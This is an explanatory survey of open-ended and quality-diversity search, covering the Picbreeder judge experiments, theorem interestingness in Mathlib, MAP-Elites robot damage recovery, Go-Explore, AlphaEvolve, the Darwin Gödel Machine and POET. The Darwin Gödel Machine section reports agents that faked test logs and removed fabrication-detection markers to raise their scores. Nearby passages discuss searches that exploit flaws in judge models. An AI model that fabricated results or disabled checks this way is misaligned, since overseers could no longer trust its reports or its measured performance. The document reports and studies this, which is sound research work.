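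Models did much better when they remembered one step than when they remembered none, because without memory they often published duplicates. More memory did not help further. With ten steps, several runs filled up with almost photographic soda cans seen from above. Variety recovered when the model remembered all 20 steps, but Earle and colleagues had also added a prompt warning against "redundant or boring" pictures in that setting, so the improvement may have come from the prompt.

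Personalities helped most, but only when there were many of them. With ten, each tended to stay in its own part of the archive. One looking for the color of terracotta clay published a long series of nearly identical reddish squares. With 1,000, a model rarely found a picture that suited its trait and had to work with another model's. Several traits set a concrete objective, such as finding a shape that resembles a kite, even though they were supposed to avoid doing so.

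On these measures, the run with 1,000 personalities nearly matches the human site, and its semantic coverage is as high. But between 10% and 20% of the run's archive is noisy, mostly gray patterns that depict nothing. Earle and colleagues suspect that these patterns work like adversarial images, which trigger confident but meaningless responses in a model. If so, the captioning model would give them varied descriptions, which would raise semantic coverage. The team considers the human archive clearly more diverse and evocative, but did not test this with independent viewers.

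Similar pictures also had different ancestries. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, then to a frog and then to a car. A model reached a car from an abstract bird, but then went through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Earle and colleagues see this as a sign that people make bolder jumps. The comparison covers only one pair of lineages, chosen because the final pictures looked alike.

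They also examined the network that produced a skull image bred by one of the models. When they changed one weight at a time, the image usually still looked like a skull, unlike with the conventionally trained network from the earlier Skull comparison. But no single weight opened the mouth or closed an eye, as some weights did in the original network bred by humans.

Results can depend heavily on the model. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often got stuck on pictures of mushrooms, while two smaller open models produced almost nothing but noise. The experiments have also been expensive. An archive of about 10,000 pictures with full memory costs around $10,000, and Earle and colleagues spent about $150,000 in total.

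### What makes a theorem interesting

None of these experiments directly tested whether a model's judgments of what is interesting match people's. Gangloff makes this criticism of exploring agents in general, including both OMNI systems. Bradley and colleagues checked their model's ratings against human readers' ratings, but only for quality, genre and similar traits. Gangloff instead used mathematics, which has a large record of the results people single out.

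Most of the data comes from Mathlib, a library of theorems for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. It contains 237,115 theorems written by hand. Gangloff used three signs that people had singled one out:

- the authors of a file listed it among the file's main results (3,205 theorems)
- it appears on one of four curated lists, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems
- its documentation calls it by a name, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (1,684 theorems)

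The three groups hardly overlap. Gangloff assumes only that people are more likely to single out a theorem the more interesting they find it. This is reasonable on the whole, but a theorem may get its name because its author was famous, or appear in a curriculum because it is easy to teach.

The next step was to describe each theorem by numbers. Some described the statement, such as its length and how much it resembled earlier ones. Others described the proof, such as its size, the length of the chain of earlier results it relies on and the number of mathematical fields those results come from. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then found the weights for these numbers that best separated the selected theorems from the rest.

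For comparison, Gangloff asked a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, to rate how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. The theorems' names were left out of the prompt. The scores below give the probability that a selected theorem ranks above an unselected one from the same field, so 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
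|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features known once a theorem is proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

People tended to select theorems with short statements and long proofs, especially if the proof built on a deep chain of results from several fields. They also favored theorems that were unlike earlier ones and whose assumptions were written out. Once these features were known, a theorem's later use did not help predict whether people would select it. So for theorems, much of what people will select can be predicted as soon as the proof is finished.

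When the language model could also read the proof, it did about as well as the features did on main results and named theorems, and better on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to the model's knowledge of which results courses and surveys treat as landmarks.

These scores are well above chance but would still leave an automated explorer with a lot of unwanted theorems. A simple filter with a score of 0.78 might keep 78% of the main results and 22% of everything else. In Mathlib, it would keep about 2,500 main results and 51,500 other theorems, so main results would make up less than 5% of what it kept.

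The three groups of people largely agreed on what to value. Gangloff compared one set of weights fitted to all three groups with weights tailored to each. On main results, the shared weights scored 0.758 and the tailored ones 0.783, where chance is 0.5, so the shared weights kept 91% of the tailored weights' gain over chance. They kept 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems. Fields such as algebra and probability did not need their own weights, but individual authors showed small, stable preferences.

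Some of this carried over to other collections. Weights fitted on Mathlib predicted which theorems appeared on a famous list in another library, Metamath, almost as well as weights fitted on Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). In ordinary research papers, where proofs leave many steps implicit, the language model was better than the features at picking out the results that authors mention in their introductions. It scored 0.669, compared with 0.626 for features of the proof and 0.529 for features of the statement.

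A language model might remember which results became well known, so Gangloff tested the model on 1,418 papers posted after its release. It did slightly better on these than on older papers in the same fields, which memory of particular papers cannot explain. The model was less successful at predicting which results later papers would cite, scoring 0.591. Predictions based on whether the authors had put a result in their introduction and whether they called it a theorem or a lemma scored higher, at 0.625.

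The judges were language models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Gangloff's labels also come from curators, library authors and others who decide what a community puts forward, and these people may favor established topics. The results show how well a model can predict recognized choices, but they are weaker evidence of how well it can judge unusual work that nobody appreciates yet.

### Whether the judge is another objective

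A search that keeps whatever a judge approves of is once again optimizing a score, in this case the judge's approval. Zhang and colleagues accept this. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and they expect any model of interestingness to show faults when a search optimizes against it.

The noisy pictures in the Picbreeder experiment are probably an example of a search exploiting flaws in the model that judges its results. Earle and colleagues point to a 2015 paper by the inventors of the Innovation Engine, who found that image classifiers can be highly confident about unrecognizable pictures. Searches for text can exploit models too. Bradley and colleagues report that searches guided by ready-made numerical representations of text were more prone to this than searches guided by a language model's answers.

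This problem is more serious when the search has more freedom. In Crafter, the model sorted a fixed list of tasks, so nothing could evolve to fool it. On Picbreeder, pictures passed through many rounds of mutation and selection, so errors in the models' judgment could accumulate. Zhang and colleagues expect the problem to be especially serious if someone trains a task generator to get high ratings from the judge.

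A judge can also narrow the search even when the search isn't exploiting the judge's flaws. The soda cans and mushrooms were recognizable objects, as the prompt had requested, but the models kept returning to them. In mathematics, a model that favors famous theorems could steer an explorer toward similar ones. The results with Gemini 3 Pro show that using a newer model does not reliably fix this problem.

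The main reply is that judging a find is easier than specifying it beforehand. A designer who could not define an interesting story can still recognize one, and perhaps a model can too. Two studies support this. In Bradley and colleagues' experiment, the model agreed with human readers. In Gangloff's study, a language model with no training on the selections performed nearly as well as features fitted to them, and did better in ordinary papers.

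Bradley et al. and Faldor et al. rely on a related claim, that a model can often evaluate an answer more easily than it can produce one. This is a good reason to check a model's proposals with a second prompt, but it doesn't show that the model's standard is right, because a model may consistently rate the wrong things highly.

Judging is also much harder when a find is valuable for what it makes possible. Gangloff repeated the Mathlib test with definitions, which mathematicians introduce so that they can state and prove other results. The language model scored only 0.549, barely above chance. Predictions based on features of the definition itself scored 0.609, and those based on its later use scored highest, at 0.677. Definitions are stepping stones to other results, so a search that relies on a judge to pick out stepping stones early may choose poorly. Gangloff suggests keeping new definitions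 provisionally and judging them by their use.

The judge also often failed to pick the original result over close alternatives. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, of 1,467 selected results. With trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the original first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for random guessing. A search produces many such near-copies, and the judge will often rate one of them as highly as the version people would keep.

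The judge still differs from an ordinary objective because its standard changes as the archive grows, much as a novelty score does. In both OMNI systems, a task is interesting only in relation to what the agent has already learned. Some definitions of open-endedness refer to an observer in a similar way. But the prompt and the model stay the same, and together they determine which kinds of change count. In the new Picbreeder, one sentence about familiar objects set a direction for every session.

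A designer can limit the damage by using the judge to reject obvious repeats instead of maximizing its score, and by keeping some of the candidates it rejects. The designer should also have the final collection evaluated by people, or at least by a judge not used in the search, and compare it with a random selection. In long searches, people should also check samples along the way. Zhang and colleagues propose retraining the judge on such human evaluations as often as necessary, which would restore human judgment to the search with a fraction of the effort Picbreeder required.

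## Using diversity to reach a goal that stays fixed

Interestingness models suit searches whose goal nobody can write down. Many other designers can measure what they want, but a search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidates gets stuck. They therefore keep the objective and collect varied candidates to help reach it. Developers have used MAP-Elites this way to collect test prompts for language models. The systems below apply similar ideas to robots, games and computer programs.

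| System | Objective | What counts as different | Who decided this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage recovery for a six-legged robot | Walking speed | How long each leg touches the ground | The robot's designers |
| Go-Explore | Game score | How the screen looks, or where the player is | The researchers, with some automatic tuning |
| AlphaEvolve | Score from a program that the user writes | Not published | Google DeepMind |
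| Darwin Gödel Machine | Share of coding tasks solved | Not measured; every working agent stays in the archive | The researchers |

Researchers use ablations to find out how much the variety contributes. In an ablation, they remove one part of a system and measure how much worse the rest performs.

### A damaged robot with a map of gaits

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage that nobody had foreseen. Each of the robot's gaits is defined by 36 numbers, too many for a damaged robot to search by trial and error, because each test takes about eight seconds and wears the machine.

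MAP-Elites therefore did most of the searching beforehand, in a simulation of the undamaged robot. Quality was the distance the robot covered in five seconds. The descriptor was the share of time each of the six legs spent on the ground, rounded to one of five values from 0 to 1, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Each map took 40 million simulated trials, or two weeks on a 16-core computer, and ended with about 13,000 gaits.

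When the real robot slows down, it searches the map as follows:

1. It takes the simulated speeds in the map as its first predictions.
2. It picks the gait with the highest value of predicted speed + 0.05 × uncertainty. At first all gaits are equally uncertain, so it picks the fastest.
3. It walks for five seconds and measures its speed with a camera.
4. It corrects the prediction for this gait and for similar ones.
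5. It stops if its best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

The fourth step uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process. After a single test of gait A, the correction for another gait B is approximately

new prediction for B = map speed of B + k × (measured speed of A − map speed of A)

where k is the similarity of the two descriptors, from 1 for identical gaits to almost 0 for very different ones. With the team's settings, k is about 0.75 for gaits that differ by 0.25 in the ground time of one leg. Suppose the map gives A a speed of 0.40 meters per second and B a speed of 0.38, but A reaches only 0.12 on the damaged robot. The prediction for B then drops to 0.17. A very different gait with a map speed of 0.30 keeps its prediction, so the robot tries it next. One failed test can therefore rule out a whole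 group of gaits, such as those that put weight on a broken leg.

Cully and colleagues tested the real robot with one leg shortened, unpowered or missing, and with two legs missing. Its standard gait reached 0.24 meters per second before the damage and 0.03 to 0.05 after it. The new gaits had median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24. Across the four kinds of damage, finding a new gait took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds.

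The ablations took place in simulation, with each of the six legs removed in turn. The figures are median speeds in meters per second.

| Method used after the damage | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random choice from the map | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Statistical model and map, but without the map's speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Gradient search in the map | 0.13 | 0.23 |
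| Statistical model without a map | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Gradient search without a map | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The map clearly matters most, since even choosing gaits from it at random worked far better than either method without it. But the methods without a map also lacked the 40 million simulated trials, so these ablations show the value of the whole map and don't isolate the effect of its variety. A better test of diversity would have given the robot thousands of gaits from an ordinary search for speed.

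The choice of descriptor made little difference. Cully and colleagues tried ten others, including the robot's tilt and the energy each leg used, and also drew six features at random from a pool of 63. After 17 trials, the random descriptors gave a median speed of 0.232, compared with 0.241 for ground contact, and the worst of the others gave 0.204. In the gauntlet mazes, a poor descriptor had ruined the search. The choice probably matters less for the robot because the map only has to contain some gait that still works. Researchers had also devised all 63 features to describe walking, so even the random descriptors included some knowledge of the task.

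A second experiment, with a robot arm that drops a ball into a bin, showed a limit of the method. The descriptor was the gripper's position. MAP-Elites built the map without using the bin's location, so the same map would work for a bin anywhere within reach. The arm recovered in every run from 12 of 14 kinds of damage. With the other two, it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs, because the solutions that still worked were outside the map. *Quality Diversity Algorithms* recommends a varied collection as preparation for future changes, but a collection helps only if it contains a solution that works after the change.

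### Go-Explore and the definition of a cell

Some video games give points so rarely that a learning agent may never find the first one. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) attributes many failures on such games to detachment, in which an algorithm loses track of promising places it has reached, and derailment, in which its random exploratory moves prevent it from getting back to them.

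Their method, Go-Explore, addresses both faults with an archive of game states:

1. The program picks a stored state, with a preference for promising ones.
2. It returns to that state, usually by loading a saved copy of the game.
3. It explores from there, for example by taking random actions.
4. It assigns every state it meets to a cell.
5. It stores a state if the cell is new, or if it reached a known cell by a better route, such as one with a higher score or fewer steps.

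A second phase trains an agent on the best recorded routes so that it can cope with random disturbances. The archive resembles the one in MAP-Elites, but its purpose is to reach new places rather than to collect different styles of play.

*Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, describes the cells as "interestingly different game states". In the 2020 experiments, the standard version assigns frames to cells using a shrunken copy of the screen. Frames that look alike at low resolution share a cell, and the program keeps adjusting the resolution to avoid too many or too few cells. This requires no knowledge of the particular game. For two games, the researchers also tried cells based on the player's room and coordinates. For Montezuma's Revenge, these cells also took into account the level and the player's keys. The table shows average scores after the second phase.

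| Game | Average human | Best earlier algorithm | Cells from the screen | Cells from position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,954 | 102,571 |

Go-Explore beat both the average human and earlier algorithms even with the less hand-made cells. With the hand-made cells, it scored about 40 times as high in Montezuma's Revenge and 15 times as high in Pitfall. Both versions had the same objective, so the gain came from the designers' knowledge of the games. In Montezuma's Revenge, some of the gain came from choosing states better, by considering whether the program had already visited neighboring cells. This made little difference in Pitfall, so the descriptor probably explains most of the gain there.

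Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that received a reward only when it put an object on the right shelf. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm never received a reward in a billion frames. As a control, they gave an algorithm extra rewards for visiting rare cells, using the same cells as Go-Explore. It also failed to reach the goal in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's exploration phase used. So rewarding variety was not enough here, even with a suitable descriptor. The search also needed a way to return to states it had found, which Go-Explore did by restoring the simulator.

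### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) searches for computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a function that runs each new program and returns one or more scores. The system picks a parent program from its database and puts it in a prompt with several others as inspiration. A Gemini language model proposes changes to the parent's code, the evaluator scores the result, and promising programs go into the database.

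AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous record for a method of this kind was 49 and had stood for 56 years. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. Google also uses a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

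The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites and the island model, in which several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange candidates. Novikov and colleagues don't say which features define the database's cells, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) also points out, so we can't tell how much knowledge of the goal went into choosing those features.

The ablations cover matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The version without evolution gave the language model the same starting program every time and did clearly worse on both tasks. Because this version had no database at all, the result shows that building on earlier programs helps, but not whether keeping different ones does, since a search that always continued from its best program would also build on earlier work.

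In another ablation, a single small model replaced the usual mixture of small and large ones, and performance dropped. The team presents the mixture as a source of variety, but the large model is also more capable, so either could explain the drop. The team also found that optimizing several scores often improved the one they cared about. They suggest that programs that excel by different standards give the language model more varied examples, but the ablations do not test this.

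### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read, edit and run code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which such agents rewrite their own software. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the new system tests each change on coding tasks.

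The search starts with one simple agent. In each round, the program picks a parent from the archive. The parent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, which works as a minimal criterion. The program favors parents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance of being picked. The program uses no descriptor to measure how much the agents differ. The language model does not change, and agents cannot alter the rules of the search.

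After 80 rounds using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. It had gained tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and it made several attempts at a task before choosing the best one. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% and the evolved one 59.5%, so the changes also helped a model that wasn't used in the search.

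The 50% score on SWE-bench Verified is now hard to interpret. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a measure of coding ability in February 2026, after an audit found faulty tests and evidence that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Comparisons between agents that use the same model are less affected. On Polyglot, a second benchmark, the best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full set, probably because the search favored agents that suited those 50 tasks or were lucky on them.

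In the control run without an archive, each agent modified the latest version that could still edit code. The full system did better on both benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues explain that without an archive, one bad change handicaps every later agent. But a search could also avoid this by returning to its best agent after a bad change, so the control shows the value of being able to go back, not of keeping many different agents.

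The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent is more direct evidence for stepping stones. Two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded both. But these scores are noisy. A score based on 60 tasks, for example, is typically off by five or six percentage points, so an ancestor that seemed worse may have been as good as its parent.

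Keeping a varied archive doesn't protect against a flawed objective. Sakana AI, a company where some of the team worked, reported that one agent had faked a log of successful tests that it never ran. The researchers then used the same system to try to reduce such fabrications. One agent got a high score by removing the markers used to detect fabrication, without solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues report finding no harmful or malicious behavior in the agents, but they warn that such a loop could amplify faults that a benchmark doesn't measure.

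Researchers have since changed how the search chooses parents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses a measure based on an agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants). This resembles Kistemaker and Whiteson's idea of judging a genotype by the prospects of its descendants, though they could calculate those prospects only on an artificial grid. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues this line of work.

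### Diversity in later program searches

Other teams have run the comparison that AlphaEvolve's ablations lack. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system and compares three ways of choosing which programs to keep:

- MAP-Elites with an ordinary grid
- MAP-Elites with Voronoi cells
- a simple rule that admits a new program to a full collection only if it beats the worst one there

The paper calls MAP-Elites "clearly necessary" for surpassing AlphaEvolve's results, and Voronoi cells worked best. All three versions could build on earlier programs, so the comparison is better evidence that diversity itself helps. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) also found evidence for diversity. On one task, performance improved as the search combined programs from different islands more often, up to half of the time, the highest rate tested. Performance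 dropped significantly when the search did not group similar algorithms within each island.

The descriptors in some of these systems are crude. *RankEvolve* (2026), a search for better document retrieval algorithms, sorts programs by code length and by how much their text differs from that of other programs. Renaming every variable would change the second measure without changing what the program does. Since the code is the genotype here, this is the old problem of different genotypes with the same behavior. *RankEvolve* argues that a search that always altered the best program would soon stagnate. The CodeEvolve comparison supports this, but a descriptor based on what programs do might work better than one based on their text.

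These systems also use diversity in the language model's prompt. In ordinary MAP-Elites, the map supplies the parents. In OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, it also supplies examples for the prompt. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) treats supplying these examples as a separate component, which adds varied programs to the prompt without changing the choice of parent. It concludes that no harness, its term for the software around the model, is universally superior.

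It is unclear whether diversity still helps with stronger models. A strong model might suggest varied ideas without an archive, or it might make better use of the varied examples in one. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of samples from its language models, whereas FunSearch, an earlier system with smaller models, used millions. This suggests that better models need fewer attempts, but not that the attempts can all start from the same program. To settle the question, researchers would have to run the same search with and without a varied archive, using both a weaker and a stronger model. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve use islands to keep the search from settling too early. The paper's own system has a second agent that rejects programs that exploit the evaluator.

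### What this means for abandoning objectives

These results count against the general advice to drop the objective for ambitious goals. Researchers had tried for 56 years to improve on 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve succeeded while optimizing a score. Stanley and Lehman might reply that this goal was less ambitious than it seemed, because small improvements to the search program happened to lead to it. But nobody could have known that beforehand, so it would not have helped anyone decide whether to keep the objective.

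Their reason for the advice holds up better. In these systems, a candidate can survive without being the best so far, and the CodeEvolve comparison suggests that this matters. Go-Explore, which Lehman and Stanley helped develop, comes closest to a search without an objective. Until the robot arm first put an object on the right shelf, the task gave no reward to follow, and the search depended on reaching new cells. Go-Explore then used the objective to identify the successful routes, much as novelty search uses the goal only to decide when to stop. When a score gives no useful direction at first, a designer can therefore ignore it and use it later to choose and refine solutions.

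All four systems worked on problems where a computer could measure success easily and repeatedly. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve cannot handle tasks that require manual experiments. Its success is little evidence that the approach would work for aims such as founding a new field of research, for which nobody knows how to write an evaluator.

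## Building a search that makes its own problems

Go-Explore, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine worked on problems that people had supplied. A search on a fixed problem eventually runs out of meaningful novelty. For example, once robots have stopped in every part of a maze, new end positions differ from old ones by a few centimeters. A longer descriptor that records the route postpones this, because there are more routes than end positions, but most of the extra routes require no new skill.

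Novelty search and quality-diversity push candidates to differ, but the environment stays the same. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) see this as the main limit of both methods in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. Natural evolution produces problems as well as solutions. Leaves high on a tree are a problem for animals on the ground, and the giraffe is one solution. The giraffe then becomes part of other species' environment, such as that of its parasites. Several systems try to reproduce this process by letting the search change the environment too.

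### Why the early artificial worlds slowed down

In Tierra, parasites and their hosts already posed problems for one another. Wang and colleagues point out that the rest of the environment never changes in most systems of this kind. Robots that evolve to push each other off a pedestal may get very good at it, but they will never have to do anything else.

Soros and Stanley proposed four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution in 2014. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion to reproduce, new individuals must create new ways of meeting it, individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and the encoding must not limit how complex they can become. By this account, a more detailed world does not help if its organisms never create new ways to survive and reproduce.

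To tell whether a world has slowed down, researchers need a measure of innovation that doesn't assume a goal. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed the best-known one in the 1990s. It rests on the idea that useful components, such as genes or species, tend to persist. Suppose that genes in a comparison run without selection rarely last more than 20 generations. A gene that has lasted 15 may simply have been lucky, but one that has lasted 200 is probably useful. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* lists three measures:

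- **Diversity** is the number of components in the system.
- **Mean cumulative activity** is the activity that components have built up over their lifetimes, averaged over all of them, after subtracting the part that selection does not explain.
- **New activity** shows whether new components are arriving and persisting.

According to *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022), a system passes the test for unbounded evolution if its new activity is always positive and its diversity or mean cumulative activity (or both) keeps growing. When Bedau applied these statistics to Tierra, it did not reach the highest class. Geb passed such a test, but Lehman and Stanley judged it far less inventive than nature.

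One reason for the mismatch is that the statistics measure how long a component lasts, not what it does. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* notes that they do not distinguish new traits that build on earlier ones from those that do not. A world that kept adding harmless variations on one useful trait might therefore score well. The result also depends on whether the experimenter counts genes, species or behaviors, a decision much like choosing a descriptor. No finite run can show that growth will continue forever.

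*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* still considers this the best available test, although few researchers use it. Others prefer MODES, a newer set of measures. In December 2025, *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* reported that there was still no full consensus on how to define open-ended evolution.

### Mazes and solvers that evolve together

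In 2017, Brant and Stanley presented minimal criterion coevolution, which evolves mazes alongside the neural networks that steer robots through them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one current maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one current network solves it. Over a single run, the mazes became more complex and the networks continued to solve them.

The method needs no descriptor, archive or score for progress. The designer still decides how to encode a maze and what counts as solving it, but not which mazes are interesting.

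Wang and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the program. A network that barely solves its maze is as eligible to reproduce as one that solves it well, so nothing rewards mastery. The program also discards any maze that no current network can solve, even if one could learn it with a little training. Mazes therefore get harder only when a random change produces a harder one that some network can already solve.

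### POET

POET adds training to this scheme. It keeps a set of environments, each paired with an agent that learns to cope with it. In the first experiments, the environments were two-dimensional obstacle courses and the agents were neural networks controlling a two-legged walker. A few numbers set each course's ranges of stump height, gap width and step height, its number of steps, and the roughness of its ground.

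The walker receives a reward at each moment of a trial:

reward = 130 × distance moved forward − 5 × change in body angle − 0.00035 × torque at the joints

A fall costs 100 points and ends the trial. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230. The search runs as follows:

1. The program starts with flat ground and a network with random weights.
2. At intervals, it picks courses whose agents score at least 200 and changes some of their numbers at random.
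3. It tries the parent course's agent on each new course and keeps the course only if the score is between 50 and 300. This minimal criterion removes courses that are too hard or too easy.
4. It gives priority to the most novel of the remaining courses and adds a few of them. When there are more than 20, it retires the oldest.
5. It trains every agent on its own course.
6. At intervals, it tries each agent on the other courses. If a visitor does better than a course's own agent, either at once or after one training step, a copy of the visitor takes over.
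7. It returns to step 2.

The training method is an evolution strategy. It tests 512 slightly altered copies of a network and moves the weights toward the alterations that scored well:

new weights = old weights + α × (1/(nσ)) × Σ (score of copy i × noise i), summed over all n copies

Here α sets the size of the step, and copy i differs from the original by σ times noise i. So each agent follows an ordinary fixed objective on its course. POET lacks a final goal only in the sense that nobody decides in advance which courses it will reach.

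To test whether this detour was necessary, Wang and colleagues took five hard courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new networks on them directly with the same evolution strategy. Each course had five runs of up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores on the five courses ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed. In another case of deception, the walkers typically learned to move forward and then stop in front of the first difficult obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

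A stronger control trained each network on a series of courses that led from flat ground to the target. Whenever the network scored 200, the program made some obstacles slightly larger, up to their size in the target. This training often worked for the easiest of three groups of target courses but failed to match POET on the two harder ones.

These controls show that POET produced skills that direct training did not, but they don't show that it is an efficient way to solve a chosen course. Wang and colleagues selected only targets that POET had already solved, so the comparison excluded courses it had failed to solve. The second control had as many training steps as POET used on the target's line of ancestors, including transfers. But POET was training agents on up to 20 courses at a time, and many of those did not lead to the target, so the count left out their training steps. Wang and colleagues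 acknowledge that POET is not guaranteed to reach a target chosen beforehand.

Without transfers, POET solved no courses in the hardest group, and the courses it did solve covered less of the space of possible ones. One lineage shows how transfers can use a harder course to improve walking on an easier one. An agent on flat ground had learned to move in a crouch. Its course produced a child course with small stumps, where a copy of the agent eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred this agent back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one and, with further training, scored 349. The crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

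There were only three full runs, each taking about ten days on 256 processor cores. About half of all attempts to replace an agent succeeded. A later version of POET suggests that many of these replacements were due to noisy scores, so the success rate may overstate how often useful skills moved around.

### Comparing environments by how agents rank on them

The original POET measured the novelty of a course from the same hand-picked numbers that described it. This limited the search to stumps, gaps, steps and roughness. It also meant that someone would have to devise a new measure for every new kind of environment. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, replaced the measure with one based on the agents. An environment counts as different if it changes which agents do well:

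1. The program tests all current and archived agents in the environment.
2. It limits each score to a fixed range, so that differences between complete failures, or between easy successes, don't count.
3. It replaces the scores with ranks, scaled from −0.5 for the worst agent to 0.5 for the best.
4. It measures the distance between two environments by the distance between their lists of ranks.

Suppose there are three agents: a runner, a slow walker and one that walks with a leg raised.

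| Course | Scores | Scaled ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 290, 270, 240 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Gentle slope | 250, 230, 200 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| High stumps | 60, 110, 220 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The slope lowers every score but leaves the order unchanged, so its distance from flat ground is 0. The stumps reverse the order because the raised leg is now an advantage, so their distance from flat ground is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41.

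On the original type of course, this measure led to the same variety and difficulty as the hand-made one but needed 82.4% more computation. However, it allowed the program to use terrain that nobody knows how to summarize. Enhanced POET creates the terrain with a CPPN, the kind of network behind the Picbreeder pictures, which takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. NEAT evolves these networks, so the ground can take shapes that the program's designers did not list.

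Wang and colleagues also made transfers stricter. A visiting agent must now beat the best of the local agent's last five scores, both before and after a training step. The share of successful replacements fell from 50% to 22%, and the search needed about 20% less computation to reach the same results.

The Enhanced POET paper measures progress by counting the environments that were neither too easy nor too hard when judged against all agents so far in the run, and that the system later solved. This count, called ANNECS, leveled off after about 20,000 iterations in the original POET. In Enhanced POET it was still rising at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. The results come from five runs of each system, and a full run of Enhanced POET took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

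Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute the original system's plateau to its terrain, but the comparison changed the terrain and the algorithm together, so the two curves do not separate their effects. ANNECS also counts environments by nearly the same criterion that the search uses to admit them. It is good evidence that the system kept finding solvable challenges, but weaker evidence that people would find the later ones interestingly different.

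Ranking agents removes one choice, but researchers still chose the walker's body, its sensors, the reward, the limits on scores and the thresholds for difficulty. If the reward had ignored wasted effort, some agents would have ranked differently, and different courses would have seemed novel. The measure also misses any difference that no existing agent can respond to. OMNI-EPIC later used a language model to judge new tasks instead, which replaces this limitation with the model's biases.

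Wang and colleagues expect even Enhanced POET to stop eventually, because there will be no new obstacle courses that its walker could physically cross. They argue that the algorithm has no such limit and would continue in a richer world, but they could not test this without building one.

### Searching for whole worlds

POET's measures require agents with scores, but many artificial worlds have no agents or scores, only simple rules that produce moving patterns. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) presents ASAL, a system that searches for such rules by analyzing the pictures they produce. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet, to turn each picture into a list of numbers. Pictures with similar content tend to get similar lists.

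*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds on ASAL and describes several objectives that ASAL uses. Some set a target, such as a text that the simulation should come to resemble. Another looks for open-endedness by favoring simulations whose images keep reaching new parts of CLIP's image space as they run. A variant of CMA-ES adjusts the simulation's rules.

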